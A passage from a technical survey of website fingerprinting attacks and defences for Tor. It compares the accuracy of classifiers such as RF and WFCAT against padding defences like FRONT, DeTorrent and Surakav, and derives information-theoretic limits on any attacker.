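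Using a distance leaves another gap. Holland and colleagues argue that guessing a trace's embedding accurately is equivalent to classifying the trace, because a simple classifier could identify the site from the embedding. That holds for accurate guesses, but the defence also needs an inaccurate guess to mean that the site is hidden. A discriminator might recognise the site and be unsure only which of its ten subpages the user loaded. The generator is rewarded for increasing that uncertainty too, although doing so does not conceal the site.

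### What the discriminator cannot see

The choice of bins had a large effect on the results. When Holland and colleagues spaced them evenly instead of logarithmically, Tik-Tok reached 43.2%, slightly more than the 42.4% it reached against FRONT, which adds random padding and involves no learning. Training against an opponent was therefore not enough by itself to beat random padding.

They justify using bins by noting that a classifier given only the bin counts still identified over 90% of undefended traces in the DF dataset. But the detail lost in binning may still help an attacker once padding has obscured the counts. Holland observes in his doctoral thesis, *Tor Traffic Analysis* (2024), that most defences fail to disguise bursts whose packets are less than a millisecond apart. A discriminator given only bin totals will mostly miss such detail, so training does little to make the generator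 hide it.

Interspace is a rough comparison, because its padding also came from a search against DF. In *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*, Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) retested it on BigEnough alongside FRONT. DF identified 55.8% of page loads under Interspace and 59.2% under FRONT. An improved DF, with better training and several representations of each trace as input, identified 83.6% under Interspace and 76.2% under FRONT. Interspace therefore protected better than FRONT against the attack used in its search, but worse against the improved version. This is suggestive at most, because the defences had different overheads (56% for Interspace and 73% for FRONT). Pulls and colleagues did not retest DeTorrent, because their framework runs defences as simple state machines and cannot run an LSTM.

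The evidence is more direct for flow correlation. Holland improved DeepCoFFEA by giving it more representations of each flow, replacing its fixed voting rule with a neural network, and adding the time offsets between entering and leaving packets. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the improved attack found nearly 40% of true pairs in traffic defended by DeTorrent, whereas the original found less than 20%. DeTorrent still offered considerable protection, since the improved attack found over 80% of pairs in undefended traffic without any false positives.

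After deployment, designers could retrain the generator whenever attacks improve. *NetGuise* (2026) tests this approach for a censorship-evasion tool, with a new generator and a new classifier for the censor in each round. The censor's gain from retraining shrank from 19.6% in the first round to 3.3% in the fourth. But a censor has to decide whether to block a connection while it is in use, and must avoid blocking too much legitimate traffic. A Tor eavesdropper can record page loads and analyse them later, and updating the generator would not protect those already recorded.

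## Attackers who retrain on defended traffic

Most of the attacks described so far are standard classifiers trained on defended traffic without further changes. An eavesdropper can adapt the attack further without a generative model, by producing extra training data with the defence's own software, adjusting the training to suit one defence, or giving the classifier an input that padding barely changes. Such changes have raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points against some defences.

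### Many defended copies of each trace

A defence that draws fresh random numbers gives a different result each time it runs on the same recording. An eavesdropper can therefore record one undefended page load, run the defence on it ten times, and train on all ten results under the same label. This is a form of augmentation, which means enlarging a training set with altered or synthetic copies of its traces. When Holland and colleagues tried it on BigEnough, Tik-Tok's accuracy against DeTorrent rose from 31.9% to 48.2%. The defence had not changed, so the padded traffic already contained the information that Tik-Tok used to gain those 16 points.

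Mathews and colleagues used up to 20 copies of each trace to attack the padding programs Spring and Interspace. The Tik-Tok attack reached 80.0% against Spring and 76.1% against Interspace. The designer of both programs had reported that attackers detected at most 46% of monitored visits with Spring and 35% with Interspace. Packet timing accounts for part of the gain. But Holland and colleagues also ran Tik-Tok on Interspace traffic from the BigEnough dataset, at almost the same overhead, and it reached 44.9%. The copies probably explain most of the difference between 44.9% and 76.1%.

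The method also works against HyWF, a defence that adds no packets but splits each page load between two internet connections, such as home Wi-Fi and a mobile network. An eavesdropper on one connection sees a random share of the packets with their original timing. Mathews and colleagues applied this random split to each training trace ten times and identified 56.8% of page loads from the packets on one connection. An older attack identified 36% in HyWF's original evaluation, which used a different dataset.

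To see why copies help, consider how likely a defended trace d is when the user visits site y:

P(d | y) = Σₓ P(x | y) · P(d | x)

The sum runs over possible undefended page loads x. P(x | y) describes how the page varies from visit to visit, and P(d | x) describes what the defence does to a given load. The best possible classifier would compare P(d | y) across sites. Each extra defended copy of a load is another draw from P(d | x). A classifier that has seen only one draw per load can easily mistake a quirk of the padding for a feature of the site. With many draws, the padding varies while the page's own packets stay the same, so the classifier can learn the padding's distribution and which features of the page remain detectable despite it.

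Mathews and colleagues suggest that copies help most when a defence also randomises its noise settings for each page load, as FRONT does. The classifier then has a more complicated distribution to learn. DFD's noise is much simpler, and retraining overcame it without any copies.

The eavesdropper learns nothing new about P(x | y) from copies and needs real visits for that. Making copies also requires a simulator that behaves like the deployed defence. Mathews and colleagues could not make copies of traces they had collected with TrafficSliver on the live network, and they give this as one reason the attack was much less accurate there than in simulation.

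DeTorrent does comparatively well in these tests. At about the same overhead on BigEnough, Tik-Tok with copies identified 48.2% of page loads under DeTorrent and 76.1% under Interspace. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different numbers of copies, but padding trained against an opponent seems to have hidden more than Interspace's random padding.

### Training and inputs fitted to one defence

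An eavesdropper cannot tell FRONT's dummy packets from real ones, but the curve that determines where they cluster is public, so he can estimate how many to expect in each part of a page load. Mathews and colleagues suspected that standard training led classifiers to memorise individual noisy traces instead of learning to discount this padding. They therefore started training on a few sites with many simulated variants of each trace, then gradually added sites and real traces while reducing the number of variants.

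The resulting classifier identified 81.8% of page loads on BigEnough, where FRONT's overhead was 48%. At Tor Browser's two higher security settings, FRONT added relatively more padding, but accuracy was still 80.6% and 83.8%. In the open world, the attack detected 71% of monitored visits at 97% precision. FRONT's designers had reported at most 43% recall at 71% precision.

DynaFlow sends packets at a constant rate and periodically adjusts that rate to the page's recent traffic, so the order of packets reveals little. But the sequence of rates and the total length still depend on the page. Mathews and colleagues therefore changed DF's input to the average spacing of packets over short stretches of the trace. DF then reached 38.3% accuracy on BigEnough, compared with 18% for an earlier attack with hand-chosen features.

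That earlier attack reached 71% on the DF dataset, which contains only home pages. Mathews and colleagues suggest that BigEnough was harder because its traces are shorter and each site has several subpages. The 38.3% result may therefore overstate how well DynaFlow protects visits to home pages. In the open world, the adapted attack detected only 4% of monitored visits at 96% precision.

Both attacks assume the eavesdropper knows which defence the user has. This is reasonable for Tor, which would protect the most people by turning on the same defence for everyone.

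### Counting packets in time slots

Designing a new attack for every defence is laborious, so Shen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation*, looked for an input that would work against many defences. They estimated how much information various traffic features carry about the site, with and without a defence. Padding reduced the information in most features, but the number of packets per second carried almost as much under WTF-PAD and FRONT as it did without a defence.

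Their attack, Robust Fingerprinting (RF), builds on this result. It turns a trace into a traffic aggregation matrix M with two rows, one for each direction:

mᵢⱼ = number of packets in direction i between times (j − 1)s and js

The matrix divides the first 80 seconds of a page load into slots of length s = 44 milliseconds, so it has about 1,800 columns. A convolutional network then processes it much as it would an image.

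Suppose 30 packets arrive in one slot, none in the next and 20 in the one after. If a defence inserts a dummy packet before them, every later entry in a list of packet directions moves by one position, but in the matrix only one count rises, by one. Two or three dummies in every slot would still leave the pattern of a large burst, a pause and a smaller burst. A short delay also changes little, because many of the delayed packets remain in the same slot. When Shen and colleagues measured the distance between original and defended traces, the matrix hardly changed as padding increased, but it changed once delays exceeded about 15% of the loading time.

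The next table gives accuracy on the DF dataset, with every attack retrained for each defence.

| Defence | Bandwidth overhead | Time overhead | DF | Tik-Tok | RF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| WTF-PAD | 63% | 0% | 90.9% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| FRONT | 103% | 0% | 76.9% | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| RegulaTor | 77% | 5% | 21.0% | 47.1% | 67.4% |
| Tamaraw | 105% | 43% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 8.5% |

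RegulaTor sends a page's data in standard surges whose rate falls over time, adding dummy packets and delaying real ones to fit this pattern. Against it, RF scored 20 points higher than Tik-Tok. Blind perturbations again had almost no effect on any of the retrained attacks. On a separate dataset of 100 sites, RF also reached 93.9% against Walkie-Talkie, compared with 72.9% for Tik-Tok. Walkie-Talkie gives pairs of sites the same sequence of bursts, which was supposed to limit any attacker to 50%, but their timing still differs.

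Tik-Tok's 84.8% against FRONT is twice the 42.4% that Holland and colleagues measured on BigEnough at a similar overhead. The larger DF dataset probably gave the classifier enough examples to learn FRONT's noise without extra copies.

The eavesdropper doesn't need to know the defence's exact settings. Shen and colleagues trained attacks on a mixture of five versions of WTF-PAD, each with a different distribution of packet gaps, and tested them on each version separately. RF stayed above 96% on all five, while DF fell to 78.6% on the hardest.

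Shen and colleagues also tried to defend against their own attack, RF. Their first defence added dummy packets until the total in each time window was a power of two. RF still reached 98.6% accuracy, presumably because busy and quiet windows remained easy to tell apart. The second imitated the parts of other sites' matrices that most influenced RF's decisions, and reduced RF's accuracy to 52.6%, with 73% bandwidth overhead and 14% time overhead. They call this second defence preliminary because they did not consider attacks designed specifically against it.

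### Surakav and the WFCAT attack

Shen and colleagues did not test Surakav, but two of its designers, Jiajun Gong and Tao Wang, later worked on a stronger attack and tried it on Surakav. The attack, *WFCAT* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2024), is based on the observation that RF counts the packets in a slot but ignores their spacing. WFCAT sorts the packets in each slot into nine groups by the time since the previous packet, and counts each group separately for each direction. Its network applies filters of several sizes to these counts and learns how much weight to give each group.

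Gong and colleagues loaded each of 100 popular pages 100 times over the live Tor network and recorded the traffic. They simulated most defences on these traces but had to collect Surakav traffic separately, because no accurate simulator existed. They trained every attack on defended traffic.

| Defence | Data overhead | Time overhead | Tik-Tok | RF | WFCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
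| WTF-PAD | 23% | 0% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| FRONT | 76% | 0% | 49.3% | 85.2% | 93.2% |
| RegulaTor | 45% | 23% | 24.7% | 38.5% | 47.8% |
| Surakav | 103% | 23% | 15.0% | 30.9% | 59.1% |
| Palette | 131% | 6% | 6.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Tamaraw | 173% | 34% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 8.0% |

FRONT lowered WFCAT's accuracy by just over one percentage point while adding 76% extra traffic. The result for Surakav matters more for generative defences. Tik-Tok identified the site in only 15% of cases, but another classifier identified it in 59% on the same traffic, so an evaluation with Tik-Tok alone would have overstated Surakav's protection. In the open world, WFCAT reached 56% precision and 44% recall against Surakav, compared with 20% and 25% for RF.

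Gong and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing that depends on the page, but their own component tests suggest that the network contributed more. With RF's simple packet counts as input, WFCAT's network reached 49.8% against Surakav, 19 points more than RF itself. Adding the detailed timing gained another nine points. Much of the information was therefore in the packet counts, but RF's network had failed to extract it. This fits the original analysis of Surakav, which traced most of the defence's leakage to burst sizes.

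Retraining in this way takes little data and computing time. With only 20 training loads per page, WFCAT did better against Surakav than RF did with the full training set. WFCAT took about seven minutes to train on undefended data using one graphics card.

A difference in network speed between the eavesdropper and the victim makes the attack less accurate. When WFCAT was trained on the fastest page loads and tested on the slowest, its accuracy fell to 59.4% against FRONT and 32.1% against Surakav. An eavesdropper could reduce this loss by collecting training data over connections of different speeds.

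### Several tabs and smaller attackers

Most of these experiments assume that the user loads one page at a time. In *PrismWF*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied sessions in which two to five pages load at overlapping times and their packets mix. The PrismWF attack counts packets and changes of direction in 20-millisecond slots, and combines patterns at four time scales. They compared it with ARES, an earlier attack on mixed traffic, and CountMamba, a 2025 attack that feeds packet counts into a state-space model, a type of network for long sequences.

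The table shows results for five tabs and 100 possible sites. The score is the share of an attack's top five guesses that are correct, so random guessing would score 5%.

| Attack | No defence | WTF-PAD | FRONT | RegulaTor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountMamba | 72.5% | 59.2% | 65.3% | 5.7% |
| ARES | 83.0% | 74.3% | 78.2% | 52.9% |
| PrismWF | 88.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 53.3% |

The FRONT defence lowered PrismWF's score by less than five points, even when traffic from five pages was mixed together. CountMamba did little better than chance against RegulaTor, so an evaluation that used only CountMamba would have made RegulaTor look almost perfect. However, ARES and PrismWF were right more than half the time on the same traffic.

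In August 2026, Pan and colleagues also ran DeTorrent on live Tor traffic from 96 sites. With two tabs, 85.0% of PrismWF's top two guesses were correct, against 89.8% without a defence. With five tabs, the scores were 54.8% with DeTorrent and 65.2% without it. These are much worse results for DeTorrent than the 48.2% on BigEnough, but the sites, the attack and the measure all differ. Holland and colleagues designed DeTorrent for single page loads, and Pan and colleagues did not retrain its generator for mixed ones. Pan and colleagues also collected defended and undefended traffic in separate sessions, and they caution that DeTorrent may not account for the entire difference in scores. Still, ARES scored 84.1% with two tabs under DeTorrent, so the weakness is not specific to PrismWF.

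Having several tabs open makes an eavesdropper's task harder, but other browsing habits can help him. Mitseva and Panchenko (2024) point out that people often open several pages of one site in succession, and that most attacks ignore this. Accuracy measured on single page loads may therefore understate what an eavesdropper could learn from a longer visit.

In *Local Order Matters*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how few resources an attacker needs. They trained a network with 95,103 parameters, roughly a third to a quarter of DF's size, on an ordinary processor, using only packet directions and 350 training traces for each of 95 sites. It identified 54.2% of page loads defended with FRONT, compared with 38.5% for the best of three simpler classifiers based on hand-chosen features. Without a defence, the gap was less than two percentage points.

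When Xu and colleagues shuffled the packets within each trace and retrained the network, its accuracy under FRONT fell to 7.6%. Shuffling preserves the number of packets in each direction, so the network had relied heavily on their order. The three simpler classifiers were reduced versions of published attacks. The study shows that someone without specialised hardware can still defeat FRONT about half the time, though this is far below RF's or WFCAT's accuracy against FRONT.

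Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCSM*, reduce the need for labelled data instead. Their network first learns from unlabelled Tor traffic by matching different rearrangements of the same page loads, and then needs only ten labelled traces per site. On undefended traffic from the DF dataset, it reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for RF trained on the same ten traces per site. They also apply the method to defended traffic, adapting the network separately to each of six defences. Eavesdroppers may therefore need less labelled data to attack each new defence.

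### Defences that held up

Among defences that keep a page load on one connection, the strongest attacks were least accurate against Tamaraw and Palette. Tamaraw sends traffic at a constant rate, so a classifier has little to use beyond the rounded length of the trace. The best attack that Gong and colleagues tried identified 11.1% of page loads under Tamaraw, compared with 1% for guessing. Palette sorts sites into groups and shapes the traffic within each group to look alike. The WFCAT attack was 16.5% accurate against it.

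These defences add a lot of traffic. In the WFCAT experiments, Tamaraw more than doubled the traffic and made pages take a third longer to load. Palette increased data by 131% but time by only 6%. Compared with Surakav, Palette added somewhat more data and much less delay, and the best attack's accuracy was 43 points lower. DynaFlow's 38.3% result on BigEnough came with 141% bandwidth overhead and 6% time overhead.

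Tamaraw, Palette and DynaFlow all regulate when real packets leave, and none uses adversarial perturbations or a generative network. Delaying packets makes such defences hard to deploy on Tor, because the waiting data takes up relays' memory.

Mathews and colleagues also tried combining defences that do not delay packets. Interspace followed by HyWF reduced attack accuracy to 28.7%, far below either one alone. The order can matter, since adding FRONT's padding before HyWF split the traffic gave 59.1%, no better than HyWF alone, while padding each share after the split gave 37.1%. These combinations require two internet connections, and an eavesdropper who can watch both only has to overcome the padding.

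## Attackers who use generative models

RF and WFCAT, the attacks that did best against most of the defences so far, do not use a generative model. Whether a generative model would help an eavesdropper depends on whether he lacks knowledge of how a site's undefended traffic varies between visits, P(x | y), or of what the defence does to that traffic, P(d | x).

Some researchers have used generative models to make more training data, which can help a classifier learn about P(x | y). Others have pretrained networks on unlabelled traffic to reduce the number of labelled examples needed later. An eavesdropper can also run the defender's generator to sample from P(d | x). Nearly all the evidence about generative defences comes from tests against attackers who did this.

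### Fake traces from a GAN

*GANDaLF* (Oh, Mathews and colleagues, 2021) gave the attacker a GAN in an attempt to fingerprint websites with far fewer labelled page loads than DF. DF needed about 800 per site to reach its published accuracy, and an attacker has to keep collecting new ones because websites change so often.

Its discriminator doubles as the website classifier. For K sites it computes K scores, l₁ to l_K, and combines them:

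D(x) = Z(x) / (Z(x) + 1), where Z(x) = exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_K)

D(x) is the estimated probability that trace x is real, and exp(l_k) / Z(x) is the estimated probability that a real trace came from site k. With two sites and scores of 2 and −1, Z(x) is about 7.8. The network then estimates an 89% chance that the trace is real and, if it is real, a 95% chance that it came from the first site.

The discriminator trains on a few labelled traces, many unlabelled real ones, and the generator's fakes. The fakes help the discriminator learn what real traffic looks like, but they have no site labels, so they don't add examples of any particular site. The generator is trained to match the average features of real traces at an inner layer of the discriminator, which makes it less likely to exploit a single mistake in the discriminator's final output.

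Oh and colleagues tested the attack on the home pages of 100 sites. The unlabelled data came from loading each of 100 other sites 2,500 times.

| Labelled loads per site | GANDaLF | DF | Var-CNN | Triplet Fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 60% | 25.9% | 78% |
| 10 | 81% | 79% | 69.1% | 81.6% |
| 20 | 87% | 89% | 90.8% | 83.1% |
| 90 | 95% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 84.2% |

GANDaLF's headline result was 87% with 20 loads per site, but two ordinary classifiers did slightly better with the same labelled data. On a harder test with many subpages from each of 25 sites, GANDaLF scored 46% to 47% with 20 loads per site. It did far better there than Var-CNN and Triplet Fingerprinting, an earlier attack for small datasets that pretrains on labelled traffic from other sites. It matched DF but did worse than k-fingerprinting, which uses hand-chosen features and scored 52%.

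Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the generator did not produce good fake traces. Its loss hardly fell during training, and in some runs it rose while the classifier kept improving. Any gain from GANDaLF probably came more from the unlabelled real traffic than from the fake traces. The main experiments used only undefended traffic, so they provide no evidence about defences.

### Language models that browse like people

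In *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Song, Mekala and colleagues (2026) had language models operate a browser to produce training data, so the traffic came from real websites. Each session therefore adds a new sample of how a site behaves, whereas a GAN can only imitate the traces it has trained on.

The system has two parts. A decision-making agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, receives a screenshot and a persona, such as a price-sensitive shopper, and issues one short command. A second agent carries it out by clicking, scrolling or typing. The software starts with 50 prompt templates and scores each command as

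R = s + d − k

where s is 1 if the command worked and 0 if it failed, d is a bonus of up to 0.2 for differing from recent commands, and k is a penalty of up to 1 for taking a long time. Most of the time, the software picks the template with the best average score. Every ten rounds it drops the worst fifth of the templates, and Claude writes replacements.

For comparison, 30 paid participants browsed 20 websites for over 100 hours in total, and a conventional script crawled the same sites. Nine classifiers, including DF, Tik-Tok and Var-CNN, had to identify the website from 5,000 consecutive packets taken from anywhere in a session, with no information about when a page had started to load.

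Nine classifiers were trained on scripted traffic. Several identified over 98% of other scripted traffic, but all nine scored under 10% on the participants' traffic, where guessing among 20 sites would give 5%. Accuracy rose into the 80% range when the training data included agent traffic. This rise overstates what the agents contributed, because the training data also included human traffic and the classifiers had only five or ten sites to choose from.

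Two narrower comparisons are more informative:

- **Agents instead of scripts.** With 1,000 agent-made segments per site and no human data, two of the classifiers reached 60.3% and 51.8% on human traffic. Most classifiers trained on scripted traffic stayed at or below 17%, even with 8,000 segments per site.
- **Agents in addition to people.** When the test user was someone whose traffic was not in the training set, adding agent traffic to the human data raised Tik-Tok from 50.3% to 84.9%. It also more than doubled the amount of training data, so some of the gain may simply come from size.

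Agent traffic cost about $10 per gigabyte, compared with $35 for human traffic, which makes it practical for an eavesdropper who wants to cover many kinds of user. But the participants used an ordinary Chromium browser, and the classifiers received packet sizes, which Tor largely hides. Classifiers trained on scripted traffic may also fail less badly on single page loads than on arbitrary pieces of a long session. Their failure still casts some doubt on tests such as the one by Shadbeh and colleagues, in which automated browsers made the monitored visits.

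Song and colleagues also applied three defences to both the training and the test traffic. For the attack, they trained WFNet, a classifier with a pretrained traffic encoder, on human and agent data. They then tested whether it could recognise ten sites in a new user's traffic.

| Defence | 500 segments per site | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| FRONT | 52.6% | 61.7% | 70.6% |
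| Palette | 45.8% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| TrafficSliver | 37.7% | 48.4% | 59.2% |

The largest training size is hard to reconcile with the 1,800 segments per site that Song and colleagues report collecting from people and agents combined. Still, accuracy rises steadily with more data under every defence. At the largest size, FRONT lowers the attacker's accuracy by only about five points, plausibly because it concentrates its padding near the start of a page load and most segments begin later.

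Palette looks much weaker here than in the WFCAT experiments, but those used 100 sites instead of ten, and whole page loads. Every row includes agent traffic in the training data, so the table has no baseline for measuring how much the agents helped against any defence. None of the three defences uses a generative model.

### Pretraining on unlabelled traffic

Anyone who runs a guard relay can record large amounts of Tor traffic without knowing which sites it came from. An attacker can use these recordings to pretrain a neural network before training it on labelled traffic.

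Deng and colleagues call SCSM a foundation model, meaning a network trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. It is not generative in the usual sense, because it learns to compare traces and never produces new traffic. For each training example, the program takes a group of two to five unlabelled traces, cuts each in two, shuffles the pieces and merges fragments of the traces with random overlaps or gaps. It then counts packets in short time windows and blanks out half of the windows. Doing this twice gives two different versions of the same group. The network turns these into lists of numbers, zᵢ and zᵢ′, and minimises

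−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / γ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′) / γ) ]

where sim measures similarity, the sum runs over all groups in the batch, and γ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss is small when the two versions of a group are more similar to each other than to versions of other groups. To achieve that, the network has to find features that survive cutting, mixing and blanking.

Pretraining helped SCSM on undefended traffic. Deng and colleagues used real users' visits to 200 sites, with ten labelled traces per site. The correct site was among SCSM's top three predictions 79% of the time with pretraining and 65% without it.

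They also tested TraVerse, a language-model-based attack from the 2026 ACM Web Conference. TraVerse converts a trace's burst lengths to text and feeds them to a pretrained language model. The model then trains on unlabelled traffic by filling in hidden parts of each sequence, and a small classifier learns to recognise sites from the model's internal representations. As in SCSM, the pretrained model provides features for a classifier rather than generating traffic for the attacker to train on.

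For the tests on defences, Deng and colleagues pretrained both networks on undefended traffic and adapted them with ten labelled, defended traces per site. They trained RF on the same traces without pretraining. The scores are macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the 95 sites of the DF dataset.

| Defence | RF | SCSM | TraVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.840 | 0.908 | 0.315 |
| WTF-PAD | 0.685 | 0.774 | 0.015 |
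| FRONT | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.014 |
| RegulaTor | 0.301 | 0.270 | 0.010 |
| Palette | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.025 |
| Tamaraw | 0.062 | 0.069 | 0.001 |

SCSM did much better than RF under WTF-PAD but slightly worse under FRONT and RegulaTor. Against TrafficSliver, the sixth defence, it beat RF by one to four points, depending on how the defence split the traffic. Pretraining on undefended traffic therefore seems a poor substitute for defended examples. RF did far better under FRONT when Shen and colleagues trained it on the full DF dataset.

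TraVerse's scores under the defences are close to guessing, but this shows the weakness of the attack rather than the strength of the defences. It scored 0.015 under WTF-PAD, where RF scored 0.685 with the same labelled data. TraVerse did much better on the real users' traffic, where its top three guesses included the right site about 63% of the time, slightly more often than RF's. The defence scores also come from a competitor's tests, in which TraVerse had the same pretraining data and number of training passes as SCSM. This makes the comparison even, but the setup may not suit a language model.

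*Realistic Website Fingerprinting By Augmenting Network Traces* (Bahramali, Bozorgi and Houmansadr, 2023) describes NetCLR, which pretrains in a similar way but without a generative model. Hand-written rules alter the bursts in a trace to imitate unfamiliar network conditions, and NetCLR learns from unlabelled traces to treat altered copies of the same trace as alike. With five labelled loads per site, it identified 80% of page loads over poor connections, compared with 64.4% for Triplet Fingerprinting.

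NetCLR is also the only pretrained attack here whose designers tested it on a defence that uses a generator. With ten labelled loads per site, blind adversarial perturbations reduced NetCLR's accuracy by 4.9% and DF's by 52.3%. Bahramali and colleagues were well placed to run this test, since two of them had helped to design the perturbations. The perturbations exploit a classifier's sensitivity to small changes in traffic, and training on altered bursts probably made NetCLR less sensitive to them. Deng and colleagues found almost no such advantage against FRONT's random padding, with NetCLR scoring at most 0.245 and DF scoring 0.239.

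### Running the defender's own generator

An eavesdropper who built his own model of defended traffic would have to estimate P(d | x) from examples, and his estimate, Q(d | x), would be partly wrong. Let δ be the average total variation distance between P and Q, where total variation distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. A classifier's accuracy can then be up to δ lower on real defended traffic than on the eavesdropper's imitations. If δ is 0.2, a classifier that scores 90% on the imitations might score only 70% on real defended traffic.

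δ is zero if the eavesdropper uses the defender's public generator and users run the same version with the same settings. In that case, the eavesdropper gains nothing by training another generator to imitate it.

The *AWA* paper argues that tests should assume this kind of access because researchers cannot control which version of a privacy tool the attacker and the user each have. Both should therefore generate their traces by the same procedure. The original evaluations of blind perturbations and DFD did not meet this requirement. AWA meets it only in a limited sense, because the attacker and user follow the same procedure but draw different secrets.

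Access to a defence's generator has helped attackers much more against some defences than others. Attackers who retrained on the generator's output recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to blind perturbations, but only part of what they had lost to DeTorrent. AdvTraffic's generator remained effective against a retrained DF classifier, but it has not been tested against a stronger one.

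### Removing a defence's noise

An eavesdropper might also try to strip out the dummy packets and recover the original trace before classifying it. Generative models can remove noise from photographs and sound recordings, but no published attack appears to use a learned model to recover original traces from defended web traffic.

The nearest published case is a simple filter, which Huang, Qian and colleagues (2023) describe in *Efficient and Low Overhead Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses based on TCP/IP Traffic*. It targets a defence that inserts dummy packets of random size and direction. In 8,000 traces from 100 websites, recorded in Edge, Chrome and Firefox, they found that a few packet sizes accounted for much of the traffic. Their attack discards every packet whose size is not among the most common. This removes many of the dummy packets, but not those that happen to have a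 common size.

The filter works only because the defence's dummy packets have a different size distribution from real packets. Huang and colleagues countered it with a defence that draws dummy packet sizes from the real distribution. Tor's dummy cells are already the same size as its real cells, so a filter based on cell size could not tell them apart.

In a follow-up, *Enhancing Resilience in Website Fingerprinting*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept the filter and added a second attack, a form of augmentation that trains on traffic with artificial noise and leaves the noise in place. They tested the methods on several defences, including random padding, Walkie-Talkie and WTF-PAD, using ordinary web traffic and Tor traffic without packet sizes.

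Shan and colleagues came closer to a learned method by training a classifier to detect Dolos's patches, but it did little better than guessing. The lack of a published noise-removal attack is weak evidence that defences are safe from one. This lack may matter little in practice, because an eavesdropper only has to identify the site and can train a classifier to do so without restoring the trace. No model could recover information that a defence had fully erased.

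### What has been tested on generative defences

Most of the attacks that use generative models or pretraining have never faced a defence built on a generative model:

| Attacker's method | Ordinary defences tested | Defences with a generator tested |
|---|---|---|
| GANDaLF's fake traces | None in the main experiments | None |
| Browsing agents | FRONT, Palette, TrafficSliver | None |
| SCSM and TraVerse | WTF-PAD, FRONT, RegulaTor, Tamaraw, Palette, TrafficSliver | None |
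| NetCLR (rule-based) | The same six, in tests by Deng and colleagues | Blind perturbations |
| Training on the defence's own output | Many, including FRONT and DFD | Blind perturbations, AdvTraffic, DeTorrent, Surakav |

The direct evidence therefore concerns attackers who run the defence and train a classifier on the defended traffic. These attackers removed nearly all the protection of blind perturbations and substantially weakened DeTorrent and Surakav, so an eavesdropper evidently does not need a generative model to seriously weaken a generative defence.

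It is an open question whether browsing agents would help the attacker further. They could show him more about how a site behaves for different people, which should be useful against any defence that leaves some of that behaviour visible. But people's browsing might also affect the defence. DeTorrent's generator was trained on automated page loads and sets the amount of padding according to recent traffic, so it could protect long, interactive sessions better or worse than the published figures suggest. Song and colleagues' tests do not settle this, because FRONT's padding does not depend on the page's traffic, and Palette and TrafficSliver work on different principles.

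RegulaTor is the closest comparison for pretraining because, like Surakav, it fits real packets to a traffic pattern. SCSM did not beat RF against RegulaTor, which suggests that pretraining on undefended traffic might not help much against Surakav either. The result may not carry over, though, because Surakav changes its pattern with every page load, while RegulaTor uses a standard one.

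## Limits that hold for every attacker

Each accuracy figure so far describes one attack, and a stronger one may appear later. But some limits apply to all attacks, including those that use generative models and those not yet invented, because the limits depend only on how much the defended traffic varies with the site.

### Bayes error and information

An ideal attacker would know exactly how likely each site is to produce each possible trace. On seeing a defended trace d, he would name the most probable site, and his error rate would be

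R* = 1 − E[ max over y of P(y | d) ]

where P(y | d) is the probability that d came from site y, and E averages over traces. This is the Bayes error, and 1 − R* is the true value of A_adaptive.

In the earlier example of sites A and B, where a defence adds between 0 and 60 packets at random, the best attacker is right about two thirds of the time. The Bayes error is therefore about one third, and no amount of training or computation can reduce it.

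If k equally likely pages produce identical traffic, each has a probability of 1/k given the trace, so no attacker can expect to identify the right page more than 1/k of the time. With four such pages, the limit is 25%. The limit is higher if people visit some of the pages more than others. When one page receives 70% of the group's visits, an attacker who always names it is right 70% of the time.

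The traffic has to be identical in everything the attacker can observe. *DeepSE-WF* (Veicht, Renggli and Barradas, 2022) points out that Walkie-Talkie's paired sites still differ in timing, so Tik-Tok, which uses timing, reached up to 97% accuracy against the defence, while DF, which does not, stayed at 49.7%.

Information leakage measures the same dependence in bits. Let Y be the site and D the defended trace. The mutual information between them is

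I(Y; D) = H(Y) − H(Y | D)

where H(Y) is the attacker's uncertainty about the site before he sees the trace and H(Y | D) is his average uncertainty afterwards. For N equally likely sites, H(Y) is log₂ N, so with 95 sites there are 6.57 bits to learn.

The data-processing inequality states that I(Y; g(D)) ≤ I(Y; D) for any computation g, even one that uses random numbers, as a generative model does, provided those numbers are independent of the user's visit. A model that tries to reconstruct the original trace therefore cannot add information about the site, though it could help a real attacker by putting the existing information into a form that his classifier handles better. Extra training data doesn't raise the limit either, because the ideal attacker already knows the distributions it could teach him.

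However, more observations of the user can raise the limit. If each visit to a site leaks 3 bits and the defence draws fresh random numbers every time, two visits can leak up to 6 bits. Knowing the user's habits also helps the attacker, because it reduces H(Y) before the attacker observes any traffic.

The inequality also applies to the defence, so padding that depends only on the trace and random numbers cannot make the traffic as a whole more revealing. This rule does not cover Dolos, which chooses a patch for each website, because the patch itself could carry information about the site.

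### From bits to accuracy

Fano's inequality converts leakage into a minimum error rate. For any classifier with error rate R,

H(Y | D) ≤ h(R) + R · log₂(N − 1)

where h(R) = −R log₂ R − (1 − R) log₂(1 − R). The term h(R) is the uncertainty about whether the classifier's answer is correct. The other term covers the uncertainty that remains if it is wrong, when the site could be any of the other N − 1. Since h(R) is never more than 1, a simpler version for equally likely sites is

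R ≥ (log₂ N − I(Y; D) − 1) / log₂(N − 1)

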